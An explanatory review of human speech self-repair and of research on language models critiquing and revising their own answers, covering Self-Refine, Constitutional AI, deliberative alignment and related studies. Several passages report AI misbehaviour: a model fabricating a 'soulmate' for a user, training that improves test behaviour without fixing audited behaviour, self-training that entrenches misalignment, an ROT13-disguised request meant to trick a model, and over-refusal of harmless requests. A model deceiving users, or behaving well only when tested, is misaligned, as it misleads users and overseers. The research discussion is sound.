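A quarter of the repairs in Levelt's corpus were covert, a label he used for hesitations and repetitions that a listener could hear. He warned that it is almost impossible to tell what prompted them, but his own analysis of colour names suggests that many had nothing to do with rejecting a wrong word. Speakers hesitated more before rarer colour names, but their outright errors were not reliably linked to how common the name was. When they hesitated, they may often have been struggling to recall the sound of the right word.

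Nooteboom and Quené also doubt that speakers check themselves by listening. In their earlier work, masking people's voices with loud noise did not reduce the number of errors they detected, even those detected after they had begun to speak. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe patients who understand speech well but miss their own errors, and a woman who could barely understand speech yet corrected many of her mispronunciations. Such cases favour a rival theory, in which several candidate words are active at once and a close contest between them signals a possible error. The correct word is usually among the losing candidates, which would explain how a speaker can have the repair ready when they stop. On this theory, generating and checking speech are parts of the same competition, so the mind does not finish a draft and then read it back.

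### Slips that people hold back

Mistakes in a tongue-twister carry little social risk. Speakers may try harder to stop themselves from saying an embarrassing word, and experiments from the 1970s and 1980s suggest that they can.

The experiments try to provoke spoonerisms, in which two words swap their first sounds. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* explains the technique. Participants silently read pairs of words and occasionally have to say a pair aloud. Someone who has just read "barred dorm" and "bought dog" is more likely to say "barn door" when the screen shows "darn bore".

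Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) chose some pairs so that the swap would produce a taboo phrase. According to *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a review that defends Levelt's theory, participants made fewer swaps with pairs like "hit shed" than with harmless ones like "mad back". The researchers also measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that conductance was higher on taboo trials even when the participant made no slip. The usual interpretation is that the taboo phrase formed in inner speech and alarmed the speaker, who did not say it aloud.

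A lower rate of taboo slips would not be enough to show this, because people might just be less likely to form taboo phrases. The skin response is better evidence, although a participant who noticed the rude possibility while reading might react in the same way without having planned to say it. *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (2024) again found fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, and participants also took longer to begin their answers on taboo trials. This delay would be expected if they were holding something back, though the experiment produced few slips of either kind.

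The delay may also explain why these results differ from those of Nooteboom and Quené, whose participants were trying to speak as fast as possible. Waiting a little gives the check time to finish before the first sound. Silent repair could then be rare in rapid, harmless talk and more common when the speaker has a reason to be careful. No experiment described here varied both the speed and the stakes, so this is a guess.

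### Planning for a particular listener

In most slips, speakers fail to say what they meant. But a speaker can also say exactly what they meant and still confuse the listener, for example by mentioning "the other one" to someone who has seen only one. Psycholinguists call adapting speech to a listener's needs "audience design". They disagree about whether speakers do it from the start or first plan from their own point of view and then adjust.

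*When do speakers take into account common ground* (Horton and Keysar, 1996) argues for adjustment. In its experiment, as described in *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production* (Ferreira, 2019), a speaker and a listener saw different parts of a display. A shape moved from the speaker's side to the listener's, sometimes changing on the way, and the speaker had to describe it so that the listener could tell whether it had changed. The speaker could also see a second shape, such as a smaller circle. Half the speakers thought the listener could see it too, and the other half knew the listener could not. Saying "the larger circle" helps only a listener who can see the smaller one.

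Under time pressure, speakers fairly often described a shape by comparing it with a second one, even when they knew that the listener couldn't see the second shape. They did so less when they had more time. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say without considering what the listener knows, then check the plan for anything the listener doesn't share. If so, even choosing what to mention partly involves drafting and revising.

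However, the final descriptions don't prove that speakers started with an egocentric draft. A speaker who considered the listener from the beginning, but needed time to work out what the listener could see, would also do worse when hurried. Extra time doesn't always help. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (2018), speakers doing an easy task still gave away information that only they were supposed to have, even after the researchers explicitly drew their attention to the listener's perspective.

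Later work suggests that some audience design happens in the first pass, and Ferreira's review collects many examples. Adults use simpler words with children without first composing an adult sentence and translating it. In an experiment by Brennan and Clark, speakers who had needed the word "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from others kept using it with the same partner after the other shoes were gone. With a new partner, they more often went back to "shoe". In both cases, the speaker knows the relevant fact about the listener before choosing any words.

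Other faults arise only once the speaker has found the words. Ferreira and two colleagues asked people to describe pictures to a partner. When a flying bat and a baseball bat appeared together, speakers were poor at avoiding the bare word "bat". They could easily tell the animal from the club, but the two share a name, and a speaker can't foresee that ambiguity before retrieving the names. Sentences that mislead the reader halfway through pose the same problem. At first, "The voter believed the presidential candidate was lying" reads as though the voter believed the candidate. Speakers generally don't avoid such sentences, although adding "that" after "believed" would fix this one.

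Two experiments on Japanese by Kurumada and Jaeger show the difference within a single language. In casual speech, Japanese speakers can leave out a small marker that identifies the object of a verb. They were more likely to include it when the object was a person, as in "the teacher saw the student", where a listener could confuse who saw whom. Ferreira thinks speakers can do this in one pass, because they know before they start that the object is a person. But speakers also included the marker more often in unlikely statements, such as one about a criminal arresting a police officer. He argues that a speaker has to try out the statement and judge how plausible it would sound to see that a listener might reverse those roles.

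Ferreira proposes that speakers test a sentence before composing all of it, by running a quick, partial simulation that contains only the features likely to affect the listener. In his example, a professor has to tell an applicant that her PhD programme has rejected him. The words "scores are too low" come to mind, she predicts that they will hurt him, and she looks for a gentler way to put it. The prediction also changes how she plans, so next time "not a good fit" may be the first phrase she thinks of. A habit of checking can therefore improve later first drafts, and tact that looks effortless may come from earlier revision. Ferreira acknowledges that this theoretical framework may be wrong, but it accounts for both the early and the late effects.

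Speakers can watch their listeners while they talk, so they don't have to predict every reaction. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych filmed people telling a partner how to build Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the instructor couldn't see the partner's workspace. Instructors who could see it were able to change an instruction halfway through, as the partner reached for a brick. Speakers don't have this feedback when they check their words silently, because the listener hasn't heard them yet.

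### Does silent repair count as forethought?

Suppose that the professor hears "scores are too low" in her head, rejects it and tells the applicant that he is not a good fit. A more experienced colleague uses the same words without considering any others. The applicant hears no difference, and it would be odd to say that only the colleague thought before speaking. Forethought here means settling what to say before saying it aloud, and both of them did that. The professor also revised her first answer, so silent repair is both revision and forethought.

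If she had said "your scores are too- you're not a good fit", she would have gone through the same steps in the same order, with a draft, an objection and a better version. The difference is that the applicant would have heard about his scores. Nooteboom and Quené's timings show how small the gap can be, since many of their audible repairs would have been silent if the speaker had stopped a fifth of a second sooner. The same reasoning applies to a letter rewritten before posting, and to hidden reasoning or a held-back draft in a language model. If this is right, whether drafting comes before checking matters much less than whether the checking finishes before the recipient gets the words.

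The best objection is that forethought includes decisions that do not revise any draft. *Language Production*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a stage called macroplanning, in which the speaker sets a goal, such as convincing a friend to see a film, and selects content to serve it before forming a message ready for wording. The professor had decided to tell the applicant herself, and to do it immediately, before she weighed any phrase. A monitor that compares her words with her intention can help her find a kinder phrase for the rejection, but that comparison cannot show that she should wait.

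The research on repair offers little evidence against this. Only ten of Levelt's 959 repairs replaced the message, and in his example the speaker changed only the order in which to describe the pattern. The experiment had already set the speakers' goal, and they could not choose to stay silent. Studies of audience design have similar limits. Do and colleagues (2022) point out that in most of them, people name or describe an object by features such as its size, colour or shape.

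Drafting sometimes leads people to change their goals. Someone writes an angry letter, reads it the next morning and throws it away. Levelt's list of things that speakers check includes "Do I want to say this now?", which concerns the recipient and the occasion as well as the wording. Speakers may decide that they don't, but asking is useful only if they are allowed to stay silent. People also keep quiet without rejecting any words. A guest who knows a friend's secret may get through dinner without forming the sentence that would reveal it.

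The objection therefore holds for part of forethought. Revising a reply before delivery can replace planning its wording, and it can sometimes expose a bad goal, but only if the check covers the goal too. Checking only whether ChatGPT's message about the beach fitted the soulmate story would not have stopped the message.

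## Whether a model can find and fix its own faults

Speakers who catch a slip in inner speech often do so a fraction of a second too late to avoid saying it. A language model whose output is held back has time to revise, so its success depends on whether it can find the faults in a draft and remove them without making something else worse.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built an influential early critique-and-revise loop. They compare it to someone who types "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, sees that this may sound rude, and turns it into a friendly request. Their loop does something similar with a single model and three prompts:

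1. The model receives a task and writes a first draft.
2. A second prompt shows the same model the task and the draft and asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt teach it to point to particular words and propose a particular change.
3. A third prompt adds the feedback and asks for a better version. It also includes the earlier drafts and comments, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.
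4. The program goes back to step 2 with the new version. It stops when the feedback contains a signal that the text is good enough, or after four rounds.

In one example, a user wants to take up table tennis, and the first draft says only that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that this gives no information about the sport and shows little understanding of the user. The next version mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, then asks whether the user has played before.

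Judges who compared GPT-4's dialogue replies before and after the loop preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time. But on school mathematics, the loop raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in noticing errors, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to at least five points, so the model could fix some errors that it had failed to find.

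The content of the feedback also mattered. When rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

### Rechecking without outside help

Seven months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without outside information. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant too, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

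Two of their GPT-3.5 transcripts show how this can happen. In one, the model had double-counted the guests who would miss a party. When told to review its answer and find the problems with it, the model noticed the error and corrected the cost of the gift bags from $18 to $24. In the other, it had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days, but the same instruction led it to report a mistake. An instruction to find problems suggests that there are some, but accuracy also fell every time Huang and colleagues tried three instructions that were worded more neutrally on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2.

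Their results conflicted with earlier reports of success, and they traced the difference to the design of those experiments. Two earlier methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Another method, in which several copies of a model criticised one another's answers, reached 83.0% with nine replies per question, but a majority vote among nine independent replies reached 88.2%.

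Huang and colleagues also objected to one of the Self-Refine tasks, in which a model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% for the original method after revision. Much of the original gain had therefore come from an instruction that the first prompt could have included. Revising the better drafts lowered their coverage to 75.1%.

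They limited their conclusion to reasoning. They wrote that models may be better at recognising an inappropriate reply than a faulty argument, and cited successful work on style and safety, including Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on its own revised answers.

### When revision helps

A loop can fix wrong drafts and break right ones. Let $a$ be the share of first drafts that are right, $m$ the chance that revision makes a wrong draft right, and $b$ the chance that it makes a right draft wrong. After revision, the share of right answers is

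$$a(1-b) + (1-a)m.$$

Subtracting the original share $a$ leaves $(1-a)m - ab$. Revision therefore helps only if

$$(1-a)m > ab.$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts with $a = 0.90$ and $m = 0.30$. It fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones. If $b = 0.02$, it breaks 18 of the 900 right ones and ends with 912 right answers, an accuracy of 0.912. If $b = 0.05$, it breaks 45 and ends with 885. The break-even point is $b = 0.10 \times 0.30 / 0.90 \approx 0.033$, so a loop that fixes 30% of the errors still lowers accuracy if it breaks more than one right answer in thirty.

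The better the first drafts, the harder it is to improve them through self-correction. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that self-correction raises accuracy only when $m > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b$, where $a$ is the share of drafts that are right, $m$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and $b$ is the share of right answers it breaks. The multiplier on $b$ is 3 when 75% of the drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a loop that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

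Reitich also applies this accounting to GPT-4's results on the 200 maths problems, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round. Only nine answers had been wrong, so the review must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Even if it changed only eight, GPT-4 would have had to fix eight of its nine errors to keep its score at 191.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the two kinds of change directly in 29 open models. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (the school maths problems that Huang and colleagues used) and Corr2Cause (questions about what causes what, given a set of correlations). The table gives four of the results, with the break-even value of $b$ calculated from the formula.

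| Model and test | Right at first ($a$) | Wrong answers fixed ($m$) | Right answers broken ($b$) | Break-even $b$ | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | None | 43.0% |

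The larger Llama model fixed a bigger share of its errors than OLMo did, but it lost accuracy because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones. The smaller Llama made almost a fifth of its right answers wrong, yet its accuracy rose 25 points because so few of its answers had been right at first. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had almost the same accuracy after revising. Many of its reasoning texts hit a length limit, so it might have done better or worse with room to finish.

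Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 models Zhang tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and pressing the model to switch its answer turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

One remedy is to revise an answer only when something about it, such as low confidence, suggests that it needs revising. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, however, the selection rule evidently missed faults. It left accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

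Both $m$ and $b$ depend on two steps, flagging a claim and rewriting it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes $m$ as the chance of flagging a wrong claim times the chance that the rewritten claim is right. Similarly, $b$ is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that rewriting makes the claim wrong. An $m$ of 0.30 could mean that a model flags 30% of its errors and fixes all of those, in which case it needs a better critic. It could also mean that the model flags every error but fixes only 30% of them, in which case it needs knowledge that it lacks. For obscure chemical facts that the model had never learned, flagging more errors did not improve accuracy unless the system also supplied the correct value.

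Scores can also rise because revision fixes only the format of an answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that in small and mid-sized models, such format repair can be mistaken for self-correction. The model's first answer may have been right but written in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies that this is incorrect and that the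 answer is 2.

The test used 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with an error planted in the working, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 79.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message but only 13.6% when it was in the model's own text, a blind spot of 83%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was smaller, at 41.4%, but it still recovered from only 42.7% of the trivial errors in its own text, compared with 99.7% of those in the user's message.

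People have a similar weakness with their own speech, but the cause in language models seems more specific. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write model answers for a chatbot to imitate rarely leave their mistakes in. In five ordinary collections of training examples, the median example contained no words such as "wait", "hold on" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The test was largely mathematical, but over 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, so the model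 probably learned a general habit of checking. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The effect also appeared in the models' internal activity. Tsui measured how this activity differed between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own, then shifted it towards the pattern for the user's errors while the model was processing its own. On the school maths problems, this raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B got right from 1.9% to 25.8%.

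Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, often in questions that the models would have answered correctly, and didn't ask the models to check anything, so the figure doesn't show how often models overlook their own mistakes. For a more natural test, he took mistakes that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as part of a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may not have known the answer to the rest, in which case changing the apparent author could not help. For a model's real mistakes, not knowing the answer could therefore be a much bigger obstacle than the blind spot.

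### Reviewing in a fresh session

If models are better at correcting text that seems to come from someone else, a simple remedy is to copy the draft into a new conversation and ask for a review there. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. Working in Korean, the model wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. Song compared four kinds of review and ran each three times.

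| Where the review took place | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh session with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A fresh session with the original instructions as well | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The original session, after an earlier review there | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

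F1 combines the first two columns, so a reviewer can't raise it simply by listing more problems. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a reliable advantage over the single review too. Song withdrew that claim and excluded one run after finding that he couldn't confirm its records were unedited model output.

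The comparison between the two second looks is also confounded, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. Writing in English may have helped the fresh sessions, because models often reason better in English, or hurt them, because the scoring program compared the wording of their reviews with a Korean-language list of errors.

The review in a fresh session reported an average of 4.5 problems per piece of work, of which only 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. But if most were false alarms, a model that acted on every finding would rewrite a lot of sound text to fix about a quarter of the errors, and each rewrite would add to $b$. Song measured only the reviews, not whether revisions based on them improved the work.

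### Faults that can be checked

Some tasks have answers that are easy to check. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check one by going through the list. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models solve such problems and then check their own solutions. Every model improved, with Mistral Large rising from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Each model turned a right solution into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the problems.

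These results are hard to reconcile with a general argument against self-correction. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue that a model reviewing its own answer receives no new information about the right one, so it can't become less uncertain. On their multiple-choice maths questions, four of five models did about as well after revising as they would have by answering afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse. But a SAT problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so a second pass can help without adding information, by giving the model a chance to do an easier calculation. The argument seems right when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or when the model lacks a fact it needs.

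Stav and colleagues found the same pattern across 23 other kinds of puzzles and questions. Two language models rated how easy each was to verify, and these ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and 7.9 on sorting words, but fell by 3.4 on recognising sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. First-draft accuracy hardly correlated with the gain, so the tasks that were easier to verify weren't simply the ones that models had found hardest.

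Programs have a similar advantage because a computer can run them. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and the error message often gives the location. But detecting a fault perfectly doesn't guarantee that the next version will be better. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a checker gave models exact feedback on drafts that broke a rule, and some models then repeated a draft that had already failed. Those that repeated themselves in the first four revisions were less likely to succeed in the next four.

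Once a model fixes a checkable error, the correction usually lasts. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a method for repeatedly verifying mathematical answers, reports that 288 wrong answers became right during the process and that 261 of them were still right at the end.

Strong reasoning models seem to gain less from a separate revision loop. On the open-ended questions in the same collection of puzzles, revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 80.9% to 82.3% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 35.3% to 47.0%. Stav and colleagues suggest that the stronger model has fewer errors left, or has already corrected itself while reasoning. The newest models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, now have more capable successors, so the exact percentages probably don't describe the best systems at the end of 2026. The break-even condition still applies to those systems, and it becomes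 stricter as first-draft accuracy rises.

### Faults that depend on the reader

Politeness depends on the reader, unlike the correctness of a solution to a SAT problem. "Send me the data ASAP" might offend one colleague and seem normal to another who asked for short messages. A model can compare the sentence with general conventions of politeness and suggest a softer one, but unless the conversation mentions it, the model doesn't know whether the sender and the colleague are friends or had an argument that morning. Relevance also depends on the reader, since a reply can answer a question fully and still tell a particular person nothing new.

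The errors Song planted included both kinds. Reviews in a fresh session found 48% of the factual errors, but only 19% of the passages that a reader could misinterpret and 13% of the errors from ignoring the setting in which someone would use the work. Reviews in the original session did about as badly on the last two. The errors were in technical material, where misunderstandings are probably easier to predict than hurt feelings.

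A second experiment by Tao and colleagues comes closer to social judgement. People and models read 908 film reviews, guessed the rating from one to ten that went with each, and could then change their guess. The average person's squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models' errors rose, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's going from 1.59 to 2.06. Tao and colleagues suggest that on a second look the models drifted towards the ratings they give by default. They report the same overall pattern for two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

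The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, who started with larger errors than any of the models and so had more room to improve. After revising, they were still slightly less accurate than four of the models had been at first. But people also tended to improve guesses that came from the models, which suggests that their gains weren't due only to a poor start. In any case, estimating how much a reviewer liked a film is a fairly different task from predicting how a reply will affect the person who gets it.

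Codenames, one of the word games that Stav and colleagues used, does involve a recipient. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others, so a good clue depends on how the partner will interpret it. Four of the five models scored higher after reconsidering their clues, two of them reliably. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 98.7% of its clues and scored lower. The gains are evidence that revision can help a model allow for its audience. However, the partner in these games was the same model, so a model's own interpretation of a clue was a much better guide to its partner's than it would be to an unfamiliar person's.

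Measures of tone can also miss what matters to the recipient. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues in which a standard measure rated 84.5% of a model's replies as polite, while only 41.7% were culturally correct. A critique-and-revise loop that stopped once such a measure rated a reply as polite would accept many replies that the recipient might find inappropriate.

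Revising without the relevant evidence can make good text worse. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compared models that corrected speech transcripts with and without the audio recording. When a model revised its own transcripts without the audio, it changed between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free ones, depending on the collection. In one case it turned "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing", which is plausible but not what the speaker said. With the audio, it left the words alone. Some of these changes affected only spelling, and a few of the collections contained few error-free transcripts. Still, a model that softens a message without knowing the reader similarly lacks evidence, and it may replace a blunt answer that the reader wanted with a gentle one that is harder to understand.

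The large improvement in dialogue that Madaan and colleagues reported is an apparent exception to all this. People outside the conversation, or GPT-4 in their place, chose the reply that seemed more engaging and more attentive to the user, so a model can evidently revise a reply into one that outsiders like better. Their choices don't show whether the original user would have agreed. The objection about incomplete first prompts may also apply, because the feedback prompt asked about qualities that the first prompt could have requested.

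There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a model can correct its own tone. None of these experiments had a model criticise and revise its own reply for tact, then asked the intended recipient whether the new version was better. If the user can supply the missing information, such as who the colleague is and what the two have already discussed, the model can ask for it before writing. Otherwise, the colleague's answer to the delivered message is the first evidence of how it sounded.

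## Reasoning before the answer, and training on revised answers

A critique-and-revise loop does not change the model. After softening one rude draft, the model is just as likely to write another for the next user, and that draft will need revising too. To move this work ahead of the answer, developers can train the model on revised replies, so that it gives similar ones straight away, or have it generate hidden reasoning about each request before it replies.

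### Turning revisions into first drafts

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used one model's revisions to train another at Anthropic. They started with a model that had learned from people's feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. The first stage of their method has five steps:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
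2. A second instruction asks the model how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law.
3. A third instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and mentions the risk of legal trouble.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions. Each time, it draws one of 16 written principles at random. Together these principles form the "constitution".
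5. The researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the original requests paired with the revised answers.

The fifth step fine-tunes the model on the requests and revised answers, without the drafts and critiques. This makes the revised answer more probable directly after the request, so the new model can advise against hacking without first recommending an app. Bai and colleagues did this with 182,831 provocative requests, and mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

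They scored the revisions with a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between replies to predict which ones people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall is desirable because every request in the test was written to provoke harm, and the most helpful answer to the wifi request would be instructions that work. Reading the replies themselves, the researchers found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The benefit of later revisions was less obvious, and they warn that a preference model's high scores are less reliable.

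They also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique first. Small models did worse this way, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful. The instruction to rewrite already listed what to remove, so the model could follow it without an accurate critique. Most of the drafts were also bad, so revision had few good answers to spoil and the break-even condition was easy to meet.

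Crowdworkers judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on people's judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found it less helpful than either. A second stage of training improved it considerably. A model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, a preference model was trained on these choices, and reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training led to misplaced reassurance. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly answered no, then assured the user that they were valued and that it was there to listen.

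A model trained on revised answers is like an experienced professor who tells an applicant "not a good fit" without first considering harsher words. Someone has already corrected the fault for that type of request, but not for the person now asking. Such training can replace revision when the same fault recurs with many users, such as giving instructions for hacking. It cannot determine whether a particular colleague would mind the message "Send me the data ASAP".

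### Newer ways to train on revisions

Revising can make right answers wrong, and training on those revisions would teach the model the new errors. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a method that reduces this risk by telling the model whether its attempt was correct. The model rephrases right answers and tries to correct wrong ones. It then learns both to revise an attempt and to produce the final answer from the question alone. A later phase of training brings its first answers closer to the ones it gives when revising.

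The method in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives a model a reference answer and asks it to repair its own attempt. The models handle images as well as text, and even the largest, with 72 billion parameters, read only 0.9% of clocks correctly at the first try. But the ability to revise with the reference in view improved with size. The reference gave these models outside information, which the models in most of the self-correction experiments lacked.

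Revising the model's own draft also keeps the training text close to what the model would write itself. In one comparison, a stronger model either revised a smaller model's attempts or wrote its own answers. The smaller model's median perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, was 3.29 on the revised attempts and 8.16 on the stronger model's answers.

Training a model on its own revisions without an outside check carries a different risk. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a procedure in which a model drafts an answer, reviews it carefully and writes an improved version. As the title indicates, this kind of training can entrench bad behaviour. If the model's standards are wrong, it will approve a bad answer, and training will then make that answer more likely.

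Anthropic still trains its models on a constitution, but the document and its uses have changed. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the version released in January 2026 relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons. The company uses it to generate training data and to rank replies.

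Training on good examples alone doesn't seem to be enough. In later experiments, Anthropic found that one type of training made Claude behave better in tests of how it acts as an agent, but not in separate audits held out from training. Such training can hide a problem without solving it. The most successful methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or trained it on documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably.

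### Recalling a policy before answering

A model trained only on good answers has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes this objection to earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, and proposes teaching the model the text of the rules as well. The model can then recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each prompt, has the model generate reasoning and an answer that refer to the policy, and filters out poor examples. Next, it deletes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning favours reasoning that leads to good answers, as scored by another model that can see the policy.

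OpenAI's example is a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The user tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its hidden reasoning, the model decodes a question about how to pay for an adult website without the police tracing the payment. The reasoning also includes the policy against helping people evade the law and a statement that the user is trying to trick the model. The model then refuses in one sentence. Zhang and colleagues argued that harmful answers may be easier to recognise than disguised requests, but here the model decoded the request before writing any of its answer.

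OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o1, its first series of reasoning models. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Avoided unsafe answers in toxic conversations | 94.5% | 98% |
| Answered harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process | 92.4% | 94% |
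| Avoided unsafe answers to requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Answered harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless questions. With images, it gave slightly more unsafe answers but refused far fewer harmless requests. Testers who looked for unsafe behaviour judged o1 the safer model in about 60% of their comparisons and GPT-4o in 28%. They sometimes preferred GPT-4o because o1 had given more detail about something dangerous, or had refused more curtly, without explaining why or suggesting where to get help.

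The comparison measures success against OpenAI's own policy, and it can't isolate the effect of reasoning because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi thinks the method works well for ordinary content rules, but compares it to telling someone to slow down and follow a manual, which helps only if the manual is right and the person shares its aims. For example, a rule about evading the police would not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing a soulmate for Micky Small.

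### The same model with and without reasoning

Some newer models let users switch reasoning on and off, which allows a fairer test. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared the two modes in four open models of up to 20 billion parameters. They generated 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result in both modes. Reasoning did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three of them more willing to answer in general and the fourth more likely to refuse.

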